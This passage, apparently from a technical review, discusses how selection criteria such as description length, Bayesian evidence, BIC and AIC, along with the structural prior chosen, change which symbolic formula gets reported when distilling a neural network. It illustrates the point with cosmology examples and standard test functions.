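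Estimating σ from each formula's own errors, which Reuter and Olivetti de Franca list as a standard option, removes σ from the comparison, but the result still depends on N. The code length for the errors becomes ½N log(MSE) plus a constant, so the errors of two formulas affect the comparison only through their ratio. If a longer formula takes 10 more nats to describe but halves the mean squared error, its total description is shorter once there are at least 29 samples, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from a millionth to half a millionth.

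### Three sources for the error scale

Work on emulators, which are fast substitutes for slow simulations, offers precedents for choosing σ. The discussion below extrapolates from that work to distilled formulas.

One candidate for σ is the network's own error on test data. *On the accuracy of posterior recovery with neural network emulators* (2025) describes a similar practice in radio astronomy, where researchers often estimate an emulator's error from test data, hold it fixed, and add its square to the square of the instrument's noise. The emulator's error is typically about 1 millikelvin and the instrument's noise about 25, so the emulator's error has little effect on the total. For a distilled formula, σ would be the test error alone.

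Test error is a sensible choice if the aim is to recover the law behind the training data, since a network that is typically wrong by 0.1 provides little evidence about much finer details. N also needs a limit, and the natural one is the number of training examples, because further queries to the network add no information about the world. If the aim is instead to describe the network, test error is a poor choice. A systematic quirk of size 0.05 is part of what the network computes, even if its predictions are off by 0.1. Test error also includes any noise in the test data, which is unrelated to the network.

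Another candidate for σ is the spread in outputs among networks of the same kind trained from different random starting weights. Features that all the networks share would then count for more than features that differ from run to run. *COLIBRE* (2025), a project that calibrates simulations of galaxies, also retrains its emulators to find their uncertainty, but it leaves out one simulation each time and records how far the new emulator's prediction is from the omitted simulation. That measures error as well as instability, whereas the spread between runs would miss any mistake that all the networks make.

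The spread would usually vary between inputs and would probably be largest where training examples were scarce. For this case, Reuter and Olivetti de Franca give a version of the likelihood in which each point has its own σ and precise points carry more weight. The method is hard to apply to quantities inside a network. The force messages in Cranmer and colleagues' graph networks can differ between runs just because each network uses its own coordinates, so a researcher would have to align them before measuring the spread.

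The simplest option is to state a tolerance. Bartlett, Kammerer and colleagues accepted a typical error of 0.1% in their formula for one measure of how clumpy matter is, because experiments measure that quantity far less precisely and greater accuracy would have been of little use. Often the tolerance is more of a judgement call. *Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology* (2025) tests several values of a threshold to balance accuracy against length and reports the ones selected.

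A tolerance can also be relative to the best formula found. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) fits formulas to an emulator of the absorption pattern that gas between galaxies leaves in light from distant objects. Among the formulas that pass its validity checks, it selects the simplest whose loss is within 10% of the lowest. As with PySR's cut-off, a longer run or a higher size limit can reduce the lowest loss and change which formula is selected. The study tests for this by repeating its fits with size limits of 20, 30, 35 and 40.

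For describing a network, an absolute tolerance seems the best of these choices, because it makes explicit how much of the network's behaviour the formula may miss. It also removes the need to convert error into nats. A researcher can require a typical error below, say, 0.01 over a stated range of inputs, then pick the formula that takes the fewest nats to write down, with each constant rounded as coarsely as the tolerance allows. Adding samples would then make the error estimate more precise without steadily favouring longer formulas. The tolerance is still a choice, and a reader who disagrees with it can apply another to the same list of formulas.

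### When no candidate is exactly true

A short formula will almost never equal a trained network exactly. Statisticians call a comparison M-closed if the process that generated the data is among the candidates, and M-open if it may not be. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli, 2026) argues that Bayesian and description-length criteria most naturally suit the M-closed case, whereas symbolic regression is naturally M-open. Most formulas a search tries are only approximations, and the operator set may not be able to express the true one.

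Bartlett and colleagues, however, say that the minimum description length principle does not depend on a true hypothesis, because its only aim is to find the most economical description. Both positions are reasonable. The principle needs no true formula, but the code length for errors is calculated as if they were independent random noise, and a wrong formula's errors follow a pattern. When the target is a network, the errors contain no random noise at all. If the true formula is on the list and the noise model is right, the principle will eventually select it over longer formulas as the data increase. If the true formula is not on the list, a longer formula can usually capture a little more of the pattern, and with enough samples the principle will select it.

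Billa and colleagues raise a second problem with the usual penalties, which assume that each constant has a distinct effect on the fit. Symbolic formulas often contain redundant constants, such as the two in θ₀ + θ₁ + x, where only the sum matters. Counting every constant then overstates how flexible the formula is.

Their own remedy is to fit the formula's constants separately on different parts of the data. The program divides the data into equal parts that cover the inputs differently, for example with more low values in one part and more high values in another. It then averages the constants across the parts and judges the formula by its error with those averages. If the formula is right and its constants are well determined, each part should give nearly the same values, so averaging adds little error. The constants of a wrong formula may shift from part to part to compensate, which makes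 the averaged version fit worse. On synthetic problems and ten real-world datasets, this method recovered the underlying functions more often than ordinary fitting and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

Billa and colleagues did not distil networks, but their approach has an advantage for distillation, because taking more samples does not make a wrong formula's constants agree. For example, fitting the sine's rival cubic, ax + bx³, to exact values of sin x gives b ≈ −0.164 for x between 0 and 0.5 and b ≈ −0.156 for x between 0.5 and 1, however many points are used. Fitting a·sin x gives a = 1 in both ranges. But the shift in b is small. Between 0 and 0.5, changing b by 0.008 changes the cubic's value by at most 0.001, so network errors of that size could hide the shift or cause one themselves.

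## Bayesian evidence and prior beliefs about formulas

Ranking formulas by description length is one version of a Bayesian calculation, and the Bayesian version makes the assumptions easier to see. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a formula f in light of the data D:

$$P(f\mid D)=\frac{P(f)\,Z(D\mid f)}{P(D)}.$$

P(f) is the structural prior, the probability a researcher assigns to the formula's form before looking at the data. Z(D|f) is the Bayesian evidence, the probability of the data under the formula, averaged over the prior for its constants. P(D) is the same for every formula, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The natural logarithms of the prior and the evidence can be added together and are measured in nats, like the parts of a description length.

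### Why extra constants lower the evidence

Written out, the average over a formula's constants θ is

$$Z(D\mid f)=\int P(D\mid f,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid f)\,d\theta.$$

An ordinary fit uses only the best value of θ. The evidence averages the likelihood over all the values that the prior allows, and most of them fit badly.

The formula θx from the previous section, fitted to 100 points with σ = 0.1, has a best value of θ = 2 and fits well only within a few hundredths of it. If the prior spreads θ evenly between −10 and 10, the average likelihood is about 0.2% of the likelihood at the best value, so the constant carries a penalty of 6.1 nats. With a second constant, the possible values would form a plane instead of a line, and the well-fitting region would usually be a much smaller share of it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, stress that this penalty follows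 from probability theory, so nobody has to add it by hand.

They also point out that ranking formulas by squared error alone gives the same order as a Bayesian ranking with a prior that favors formulas with more constants, by a factor of about √N per constant for N data points. With 100 points, each extra constant makes a formula ten times as probable before the data are considered.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared PySR, at its default settings, with their own Bayesian program, the Bayesian machine scientist, on data generated from a constant, 31, plus noise. They used 10, 100 and 1,000 points at four noise levels. The Bayesian program chose a constant every time and PySR never did, partly because PySR's score is zero for the simplest formula on the list, so a constant can't win if any other formula passes the loss cut-off. When the data came from a straight line, both programs found it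 at low noise. At high noise, PySR overfitted badly, while the Bayesian program sometimes chose too simple a formula, with an error that was small compared with the noise.

### The Laplace approximation and the Bayesian information criterion

The integral rarely has an exact solution. The Laplace approximation replaces the function inside it with a bell curve centred on the best-fitting constants. For p constants and a prior that is nearly flat around the peak,

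$$\log Z\approx\log P(D\mid f,\hat\theta)+\log P(\hat\theta\mid f)+\tfrac p2\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\log\det I.$$

Here I is the Fisher information, now a matrix that also records how a change in one constant can offset a change in another. Its determinant is large when the data determine the constants precisely.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) simplifies this further. The Fisher information grows in proportion to N, so the last term contains −(p/2) log N plus a remainder that settles down as N increases. BIC keeps the (p/2) log N and drops everything else except the fit:

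$$\log Z\approx\log P(D\mid f,\hat\theta)-\tfrac p2\log N.$$

(The usual definition multiplies this by −2, so lower is better.) For the constant in θx, the parts of the penalty are as follows.

| Part of the penalty | Nats | Kept by BIC? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points, ½ log N | 2.30 | Yes |
| Fisher information per point, ½ log(I/N) | 1.75 | No |
| Width of the prior, log 20 | 3.00 | No |
| −½ log 2π | −0.92 | No |
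| Total | 6.13 | 2.30 |

The omitted terms stay roughly fixed as the number of data points N grows, while the advantage of a better-fitting formula increases, so with enough data the omissions stop mattering. With 100 points, they can easily determine which of two closely matched formulas scores higher. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also give a version that restores the Fisher information, which penalizes finely tuned constants, but it still leaves out the width of the prior.

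The Laplace approximation assumes a single peak. This assumption can fail for a formula such as sin(θx), where several values of θ may fit fairly well. Another method estimates the integral using many sample values that gradually gather where the fit is good. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca summarise a comparison in which this sampling handled several peaks better than the Laplace approximation, but took longer and had trouble with narrow peaks that were far apart.

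### Choosing a code is choosing a prior

The description length in the previous section has the same parts as the negative logarithm of a Bayesian posterior. Matching them shows which prior it contains. In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett and colleagues find the structural part to be

$$-\log P(f)=k\log n+\sum_j\log c_j+0.87\,p,$$

for a tree with k nodes, n distinct symbols, whole numbers c<sub>j</sub> and p constants. Desmond's version leaves out the last term.

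Ignoring whole numbers and constants, the prior probability of a tree is 1/n<sup>k</sup>. In the supernova ranking, the code therefore gave the structure of the top-ranked formula, θ₀xˣ, 256 times the prior probability of the standard equation's structure.

The code for constants also amounts to a prior. Encoding a constant θ takes log|θ| nats on top of the term for its precision, and the log|θ| term corresponds to a probability density proportional to 1/|θ|. This density gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100.

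Conversely, any structural prior defines a code in which each formula f takes −log P(f) nats. Complexity measured in nats therefore still depends on a choice of prior, but the measurement makes that choice explicit and lets a researcher replace it, which is how Desmond suggests using the result.

### The trouble with vague priors on constants

A physicist fitting one known equation can often say what range a constant should lie in. A symbolic regression program fits thousands or millions of formulas whose constants have no known meaning. The width of a uniform prior on these constants affects how the formulas rank, so a wide one is not a cautious choice.

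Suppose formula A has one constant, formula B has two, and B's best log-likelihood is 8 nats higher. If each constant has a uniform prior from −10 to 10 and lowers the log evidence by 6 nats, B is ahead by 2 nats. Widening the prior to between −100 and 100 lowers the log evidence by another 2.3 nats per constant, which puts A ahead by 0.3 nats. At ten times that width, A is ahead by 2.6 nats, even though the best-fitting constants and the errors haven't changed. If the prior has no limits, every formula that contains a constant has an evidence of zero.

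An even prior can also give different evidence for the same function depending on how it is written. The formulas θx with θ = 2 and x/θ with θ = 0.5 describe the same line, but the likelihood peak is four times narrower for the second, so with the same range for θ its evidence is four times lower. A prior density proportional to 1/|θ| avoids this particular problem, as does the Jeffreys prior, which is designed to give the same answer however the constants are written. Without limits on the constants, though, the 1/|θ| density integrates to infinity, and the Jeffreys prior often does too.

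BIC appears to avoid the difficulty only because it drops the term for the prior's width. Bartlett and colleagues consider this unacceptable in general, because restoring the term with different limits would change the ranking of the formulas. Their objection is strongest for small datasets, where a few nats per constant can matter.

### The fractional Bayes factor and its cost

A researcher could use the data to set the range by fitting the constants to some of the points, using the resulting distribution as the prior, and calculating the evidence from the remaining points. The result would depend on how the points were split. Averaging over all possible splits is infeasible, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 points from 100.

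In 1995 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan proposed a shortcut, which uses a fraction b of the information in every point instead of a fraction of the points. In place of the evidence, each formula gets

$$q(b)=\frac{\int P(D\mid f,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid f)\,d\theta}{\int P(D\mid f,\theta)^{\,b}\,P(\theta\mid f)\,d\theta}.$$

The ratio of this quantity for two formulas is the fractional Bayes factor. An even prior multiplies the top and bottom by the same number, so its width cancels. Bartlett and colleagues use b = 1/√N, one of O'Hagan's suggestions, which is 0.1 for 100 points. With an even prior and the Laplace approximation,

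$$\log q(b)\approx(1-b)\log P(D\mid f,\hat\theta)+\tfrac p2\log b.$$

In the example of A and B with 100 points, B's advantage in fit shrinks from 8 to 7.2 nats, and the penalty for its extra constant is 1.15 nats. B is therefore ahead by about 6 nats, whatever range the researcher started with. The researcher still has to choose the fraction, and O'Hagan's other suggestion, b = (log N)/N, would raise the penalty for each constant to 1.54 nats.

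A larger drawback is that the Fisher information cancels out. The top integral contains a bell curve, and the bottom one contains the same curve widened by a factor of 1/√b, so the ratio of their widths is √b however narrow the original curve is. A constant that has to be right to six digits therefore adds no more to the penalty than one that could be anywhere between 1 and 3.

For example, this version of the fractional Bayes factor can't distinguish the standard equation from the supernova formula θ₀ raised to the power θ₁ˣ, so their ranking would depend entirely on the structural prior. Description length penalised the second formula for its finely tuned constants, and Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that losing this penalty may be undesirable.

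### Four structural priors

The evidence penalises a formula for its constants, so it does not penalise sin(sin(sin x)), which has none. Any penalty on such a formula has to come from the structural prior.

A prior cannot give every formula the same probability if there are infinitely many formulas. It can if formula size is limited, but it then favors long formulas as a group. If each additional node multiplies the number of formulas by four, about three quarters of the formulas have the maximum size, so together they get about three quarters of the prior probability. Each long formula has the same prior probability as each short one, but there are so many long formulas that some will fit well by chance. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* (Bomarito and Leser, 2025) nevertheless uses a uniform structural prior, which avoids any assumption about how often each operator should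 appear.

The prior built into description length depends on how many nodes and distinct symbols a formula has. It makes long formulas less probable but penalizes a sine and a plus sign equally.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use operator frequencies from a collection of formulas taken from Wikipedia. Their prior is

$$P(f)\propto\exp\Big[-\sum_o\left(\alpha_o n_o+\beta_o n_o^2\right)\Big],$$

where n<sub>o</sub> is the number of times operator o appears in the formula. To set the values of α and β, a program repeatedly generates formulas from the current prior, compares their operator counts with the collection's, and adjusts. The squared term lets the prior match how much the counts vary from one formula to another, as well as their averages. The most probable formulas have no operations at all, such as a constant or a single variable.

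None of these priors can distinguish the earlier pair, sin x₁ + sin x₂ and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)), because both formulas use the same symbols. Bartlett and colleagues use a Katz back-off model, a method from language processing that estimates how likely a word is given the words before it. They apply it to the nodes of an expression tree, so that each node's probability depends on the node above it. The model favors the sum, where each sine sits below a plus sign, over the nested formula, because a sine directly inside another sine is very rare in physics.

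They trained the model on 161 equations: 100 from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, 20 from other physics textbooks, and 41 from Wikipedia pages on equations named after people. With so few examples, many reasonable combinations never occur. For these, the model "backs off" to how common the lower node is by itself, using some probability held back from the combinations that do occur, so no formula gets a probability of zero just for being new. Looking two levels up instead of one made relatively little difference, so they kept to one.

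That short view is a weakness because a formula can consist entirely of familiar pairs and still look strange as a whole. The model also picks up habits of notation. It makes x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ about 1.5 times as probable as x(2x + 1/x)θ₀, although the two describe the same family of curves. Bartlett and colleagues point out that another collection of equations could reverse this ordering.

### Should human physics set the prior for a network?

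There is a reasonable case for basing the prior on known formulas. A network trained on planetary orbits or colliding particles may well have learned a physical law, and physical laws tend to resemble one another, so knowledge of other laws is relevant evidence if the aim is to recover that law. A formula built from familiar pieces is also easier to read. And since every ranking contains some prior, it helps to have one that other people can inspect. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo concede that their choice of prior is in a sense arbitrary, but defend it as explicit and transparent.

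Their stronger argument for the Bayesian approach as a whole is that no other method can do better on average, if the true formulas come from the prior in use. They add that the prior hardly matters once there is enough data, provided it doesn't rule out the true formula. Neither claim carries over easily to a network, because nobody knows how the functions that networks learn are distributed, and usually no short formula is exactly true.

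The argument against using a prior based on physics equations is that it discourages nested functions, and a network with two layers of tanh units computes a tanh of sums of tanhs. A short approximation needn't have the same form as the network, but the 161 equations contain no information about which forms are likely. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca warn that the Katz prior can keep a search away from reasonable new expressions that are missing from its training collection, and for a network, those may be the interesting ones.

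A physics prior can also make the reasoning circular. Suppose a researcher reports that a network has learned an inverse-square law because that formula beat a rival by 4 nats. If the prior contributed 9 nats, the network's outputs favoured the rival by 5. The inverse-square law might still be the best guess about the world, but the result is poor evidence that the network learned it.

The choice of prior depends on what the formula is for. A physics prior suits someone using the network to find a physical law. For describing the network itself, a plain penalty on length seems safer, though it too is a human preference. In both cases, a researcher can report the log prior and the log evidence separately so that readers can substitute their own prior. Another option is to build the prior from a collection of formulas chosen for the subject, as Desmond did with published theories of cosmic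 inflation. For networks, this would be a collection of formulas already shown to describe what networks compute.

### Reporting many formulas instead of one

Even the most probable formula may have a low probability. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo therefore recommend working with the whole posterior, which gives each formula a probability. They compare using only the top formula to predicting a physical system's behavior using only its lowest-energy state.

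Their program explores the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk from formula to formula. At each step it proposes a change, such as replacing one operator or a small branch. It accepts or rejects the change based on the two formulas' probabilities, so the walk usually moves to more probable formulas but sometimes to less probable ones. After enough steps, the time the walk has spent on each formula is proportional to that formula's posterior probability.

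Bomarito and Leser use a population of formulas instead. As Reuter and Olivetti de Franca describe it, the data have no influence at first, and their influence then increases in stages. At each stage, the program adjusts the formulas' weights, copies the highly weighted formulas if too few hold most of the total weight, and mutates the copies. On noisy datasets, this method had lower errors than three genetic searches on both training and new data. But the final population is only a sample, so a formula outside it gets no probability. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca consider checking such an approximation against the true posterior an open problem. For small formulas, an exhaustive search could provide the comparison.

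A posterior can give information that a single formula can't, such as the probability that the relationship involves a certain variable. Counting how often a variable appears in repeated genetic searches, as in Douven's 50 runs, doesn't give this probability, because the counts also reflect what the search finds easily. Using the posterior to average over many formulas can also improve predictions, but this is less useful for distillation, since an average of a thousand formulas is no easier to read than a network.

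A posterior also doesn't always measure uncertainty reliably. In the galaxy study, Desmond added up the probabilities of all formulas in which the actual acceleration levels off at a constant value as the acceleration due to visible matter approaches zero. The total was close to 1, but it was also close to 1 for artificial data from a law in which the acceleration keeps falling. The near-certainty must therefore have come largely from the formulas' structure rather than from the data.

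Networks pose a similar risk. With enough queries, even a trivial advantage in accuracy puts nearly all the posterior probability on one formula, just as it decides the ranking by description length.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use the term "Rashomon set" for a group of formulas that are about equally plausible, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a crime. With good data, the formulas in the set are all close to the true one and add little to it, but with poor data they can describe the same measurements in incompatible ways. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that this seems to be the norm in real datasets.

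### When noise hides the true formula

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) studied how poor data must be before the formula that generated it can no longer be learned, in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*. They generated data from a known formula with two inputs, added random noise, and sampled formulas from the posterior. They called the formula learnable from a dataset if no sampled formula was more probable than the true one.

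With 100 points and little noise, the true formula always ranked first. In one example, other formulas began to rank above it on some datasets when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6, and they did so on practically all datasets when it was above 2. The change was abrupt. Formulas with no operations, such as a constant, were almost absent from the samples when the standard deviation was below 2, but trivial or very simple formulas made up most of the samples when it was above about 3.

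A simple comparison explains much of this. The true formula fits better than a constant, but its structure has a lower prior probability and it usually has more constants. As noise increases, the advantage in fit shrinks while the cost stays the same. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues set the two equal, using BIC, and found that on average the true formula loses to a constant once the noise exceeds

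$$s^{\times}=\sqrt{\frac{V}{\exp\!\left[\dfrac{2\Delta+(k-1)\log N}{N}\right]-1}}.$$

V is the variance of the true formula's output over the range of inputs, k is its number of constants, and Δ is the log prior probability of a constant's structure minus that of the true formula's, in nats. This is an upper limit because other formulas may overtake the true one sooner, but it was close to the observed transition.

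For example, let V = 1, k = 3 and Δ = 10. With 100 points the limit is 1.7, so the noise can be somewhat larger than the variation it obscures. With 400 points it is 3.5, and it keeps rising as N grows. Under these assumptions, enough data will identify the true formula at any finite level of noise.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues say that beyond the limit no method can recover the true formula from the data alone. Background knowledge can raise the limit, because the limit depends on the prior. Reducing Δ from 10 to 0, for example, would raise the limit for 100 points from 1.7 to 3.2. A rule that happens to favour the right formula can also succeed beyond the limit, but it will fail more often on other formulas.

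They also trained small neural networks on the same data. At high noise, the networks predicted new points about as well as any method could. At low noise, their errors stopped falling because they could not interpolate perfectly between the training points, whereas the Bayesian method recovered the formula and its errors kept falling.

That floor matters when distilling a network to find the law behind its training data, because the network's errors obscure the law much as noise does. Querying the network more doesn't average those errors away, so reducing them requires more or better training data.

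The theory also assumes that a fairly simple closed-form expression generated the data, which is rarely true of a network's outputs. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues leave open how well such expressions can describe data generated in other ways.

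## How the reported formula changes with the criterion

Several studies have applied different selection criteria to the same candidate formulas and recorded which formula each criterion picks. None of them distilled a network; they used measurements, or synthetic data from known formulas with random noise added. They found that the selected formula depends on the criterion, which should also be true in distillation, because each criterion penalizes nodes, constants and errors differently regardless of where the data came from. Their conclusions about which criterion is best apply less well to distillation, because they usually rest on how often a criterion finds the true formula behind noisy data. A trained network's outputs have no noise and, usually, no short true formula.

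### Six criteria and 1,590 supernovae

In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett and colleagues re-ranked the formulas from their earlier exhaustive search on 1,590 supernovae. They kept the same formulas and fitted constants, so only the criterion changed between rankings. The formulas give the squared expansion rate as a function of x = 1 + z, where z is the redshift. The "physics prior" in the table is the Katz model trained on 161 scientific equations, which replaces the usual penalty for the expression tree.

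| Criterion | Winning formula | Rank of the standard equation, θ₀ + θ₁x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (best fit only) | θ₁ + 1/(θ₀ − x), raised to the power θ₂ˣ | Below 200th |
| Score | θ₀x | Not eligible |
| Description length | θ₀xˣ | 37th |
| Description length with physics prior | x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ | 4th |
| Description length with physics prior and fractional Bayes factor | θ₀ raised to the power 1/(θ₁ + 2x) | Below 4th |
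| Bayesian evidence with physics prior and fractional Bayes factor | θ₀ raised to the power 1/(θ₁ + 2x) | 4th |

Six criteria produced five different winners, and the standard equation was never one of them.

Likelihood increases with any improvement in fit, so the formula it selects has ten nodes, the most the search allowed, and three constants. The best value of θ₀ is 1.87, which makes 1/(θ₀ − x) infinite at a redshift of 0.87. The predicted expansion rate therefore has a spike within the range of the data, which cosmologists would not expect. The spike is too narrow to spoil the fit because θ₁ is about 1,788, much larger than the fraction almost everywhere else.

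θ₀x has the highest score because of a single very large drop in error. Today's squared expansion rate is about 5,000 in the study's units. The optimiser failed to find a workable value for a lone constant, which left simpler candidates such as x, and x gives a squared rate of 1 today. Multiplying x by θ₀ corrects the scale and gives θ₀x a score about 100,000 times the runner-up's. If Bartlett and colleagues had expressed the rates as multiples of today's value, x alone would have fitted almost as well as θ₀x, and another formula would probably have scored highest.

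The standard equation could not be selected by score, because the score applies only to formulas on the Pareto front and the standard equation is not on it. In the original search, Bartlett and colleagues had found a shorter, five-node formula, θ₀ divided by θ₁ˣ, that fits the supernovae better. The difference is only 0.06 nats, but it is enough to exclude the standard equation from the front.

Ranking by description length favors θ₀xˣ because it has a short tree and a single constant. The physics prior removes it from the top four because xˣ hardly ever appears in science. All four leading formulas are then sums of whole-number powers of x with an adjustable scale. The top formula simplifies to (2x² + 1)/θ₀. Its original form looks strange because the operator set contained no whole numbers, so the search had to build the 1 from x and 1/x.

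With this prior, the standard equation rises from 37th place to fourth. Its deficit falls from 4.91 nats to 1.72, which lowers the odds against it from 136:1 to about 6:1. The standard equation was not among the 161 training equations, so the prior did not simply contain the answer. The rise comes entirely from the change of prior, because every formula fits the supernova data exactly as well as before.

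The two criteria with a fractional Bayes factor rank the same formula first, one that Bartlett and colleagues call "somewhat unappealing". They suspect it ranks first because the Katz model takes into account only a small part of the tree at a time. The runner-up under both criteria, θ₀ raised to the power θ₁ˣ, is only 0.16 nats behind. That is odds of 1.2 to 1, so the choice between the two formulas is close to arbitrary. Description length ranked the runner-up fifth, but these two criteria add no extra penalty for its finely tuned constants.

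Every formula that ranks in the top four of any list fits reasonably well. The average squared misfit per supernova, relative to the expected error, ranges from 0.878 to 0.922. The curves would look much alike on a graph, but over 1,590 supernovae the difference between the best and worst fits adds up to 35 nats. Most of that gap is probably due to θ₀x, which rises too slowly at higher redshifts. The formula with the shortest description length fits only about 8 nats worse than the best-fitting formula.

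### Cosmic chronometers

Bartlett and colleagues also ran their original search on 32 measurements from cosmic chronometers, which are galaxies whose stars age without new ones forming. Comparing the ages of these galaxies at different redshifts gives the expansion rate more directly than supernovae do, though with errors of about 20%. Of the formulas found in this search, θ₀x² had the shortest description length. The standard equation ranked 39th, with a description 7.12 nats longer, which Desmond converts into odds of 1,240 to 1 against it.

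| | θ₀x² (nats) | Standard equation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8.36 | 7.28 |
| Tree | 5.49 | 12.48 |
| Constants | 2.53 | 3.76 |
| Total | 16.39 | 23.51 |

Although the measurements slightly favour the standard equation, the odds against it are 1,240 to 1, entirely because of its longer tree and extra constant.

Taken literally, θ₀x² describes a universe that contains only curvature. Bartlett and colleagues prefer to see it as a compromise between matter's x³ term and dark energy's constant term. Fits with a free exponent support this interpretation, giving a best value of 2.03 for the chronometers and 1.42 for the supernovae. Both datasets describe the same universe, so the exponent must partly reflect which redshifts each dataset covers and how precisely.

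Desmond says both formulas won because they nearly match the standard equation up to the z² term, which an earlier section worked out for θ₀xˣ. If matter makes up a third of the universe's energy, the remaining terms make the expansion rate from θ₀xˣ differ from the standard one by only 1.3% at z = 0.5. With errors of 20%, astronomers would need about 250 chronometers at that redshift just to reduce the error of their average to 1.3%.

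This explanation works for θ₀xˣ but not for θ₀x², because x² begins with 1 + 2z and the standard equation begins with roughly 1 + z. The chronometers still can't separate θ₀x² from the standard equation because, once each formula has its best-fitting constants, their expansion rates differ by at most about 10% between redshifts 0 and 2, which is half the typical error of one measurement.

### Two priors on cosmic inflation

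The structural prior matters most when the data are weakest, and inflation is an example. Inflation is a brief burst of accelerating expansion that most cosmologists think occurred just after the Big Bang. In its simplest versions, a single field φ drives the expansion, and the theory's predictions follow from the potential V(φ), which is the field's energy at each value of φ. Theorists have proposed many potentials, but observations provide effectively three numbers for testing them: the strength of the early density ripples, how that strength varies with scale, and an upper limit on gravitational waves.

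Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal inflationary potentials*, searched exhaustively for potentials with two operator sets. Set A includes sines, squares, cubes and square roots. Set B leaves these out and allows any expression as a power. With the standard description length, the same formula won for both sets:

$$V=\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp\phi))).$$

Sousa and colleagues note that nobody had proposed anything like this formula and that it may have no physical motivation, but it fits and has the gentle slope that inflation requires. It ranked first because this code needs few nats for formulas that repeat the same symbols. Written as 1 over four nested exponentials, it has six nodes but only three different symbols, so its tree takes 6 ln 3 = 6.6 nats. An alternative with two exponentials, θ₀ exp(−exp φ), has five nodes and four symbols, so its tree takes 5 ln 4 = 6.9 nats, and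 encoding its constant takes more. This alternative is at the bend of the Pareto front, so a researcher choosing by the bend would have reported it instead.

The winning formula has no constants, which shortens its description length (measured in nats) but also ties the result to a choice of units. Sousa and colleagues expressed every potential in units of 10<sup>−9</sup> of the Planck mass, for numerical stability. An adjustable multiplier could compensate for a change of units, but the nested exponential has none, so in other units it would predict the wrong strength for the density ripples.

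Sousa and colleagues then replaced the charge for the tree with a Katz prior trained on potentials from *Encyclopaedia Inflationaris*, a review of published theories. They used 45 of its potentials for set A and 58 for set B. The winner for set A became

$$V=\theta_0\left[\theta_1+(\log\phi)^2\right],$$

which closely resembles potentials from early supersymmetric theories of inflation, although it was not in the training collection. The double-well potential, one of the most basic in the field, also entered the top ten. Even so, the best-fitting version of the winner has no lowest energy, so it would need further terms to be stable.

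For set B the winner was θ₀ multiplied by φ to the power θ₁/φ. Desmond describes the winners for both sets as more reasonable functions that may have a physical basis. Sousa and colleagues are more cautious about set B, saying that the data still favour nested functions unlike those in the training collection. Their caution seems right, since a variable raised to a power containing its own reciprocal is hardly more familiar than xˣ. The learned prior moved the results towards published theories, but how far still depended on the operator set.

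Established potentials ranked low under the standard description length. Desmond reports that, with set B, the Starobinsky potential came 1,272nd, the quadratic 8,697th and the quartic 10,839th. The quadratic and quartic ranked low mainly because they fit badly, whereas the Starobinsky potential did so mainly because it takes ten nodes to write. Its low rank is therefore little evidence of whether it is true.

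### Five standard test functions

With real data, nobody knows for certain which formula a criterion should pick, so Bartlett and colleagues also tested their six criteria on synthetic data. They generated the data from five formulas in the Nguyen and Korns collections, which researchers often use to test symbolic regression. For each of these formulas and each sample size, they made five datasets with heavy noise. They then ranked every candidate formula of up to eight nodes.

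| Test | True formula | Which criteria picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-8 | √x | Description length always, score almost always |
| Korns-1 | 1.57 + 2.43x | Description length with larger samples; with the physics prior, at about 10,000 points |
| Korns-4 | −2.13 + 0.13 sin x | All four description-length and Bayesian criteria, almost always |
| Korns-6 | 1.3 + 0.13√x | Description length with larger samples |
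| Korns-7 | 213.81(1 − e<sup>−0.547x</sup>) | The criteria with the physics prior, from fewer points than the others |

Likelihood never ranked the true formula in the top two, because some longer formula always fitted the noise a little better. The score did well on √x, but in many other cases the true formula was missing from its ranking because it was not on the Pareto front.

Plain description length did best overall, but it also selected xˣ for the cosmological data. Whether the physics prior helped or hurt depended on how closely the true formula resembled those found in physics. The prior favoured Korns-7, which has the same form as the equation for a charging capacitor. On Nguyen-8, the true formula, √x, often dropped to third place under the prior, just behind x raised to an adjustable power. Bartlett and colleagues attribute this to their training equations, in which powers are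 more common than square roots.

### A hundred overfitted rivals

A small exhaustive search can't show how criteria cope with long formulas, which is where overfitting is worst. Soltani and colleagues tested this in their 2026 comparative study. Alongside the criteria already described, they included the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1974:

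$$\text{AIC}=-2\log P(D\mid f,\hat\theta)+2p.$$

As before, p is the number of constants, and a lower score is better. A formula usually fits the data used to set its constants better than it will fit new data, and AIC's 2p term corrects for this on average. After halving to convert to nats, the penalty per constant is 1 for AIC and 2.3 for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) at 100 points. Neither penalizes the formula's tree. A corrected version, AICc, adds a further penalty that matters when there are few points per constant.

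Soltani and colleagues chose seven functions common in the genetic programming literature and generated 100 noisy points from each, with a noise level of 10% of the function's spread. They made mutants of each true formula by replacing a random node with a random branch, then tuning the constants from 100 starting points. They repeated this until they had 100 mutants with lower training error than the true formula. They then ranked the true formula and its mutants by each criterion. The table gives the true formula's rank for each function.

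| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.1 |
| BIC | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 6.0 |
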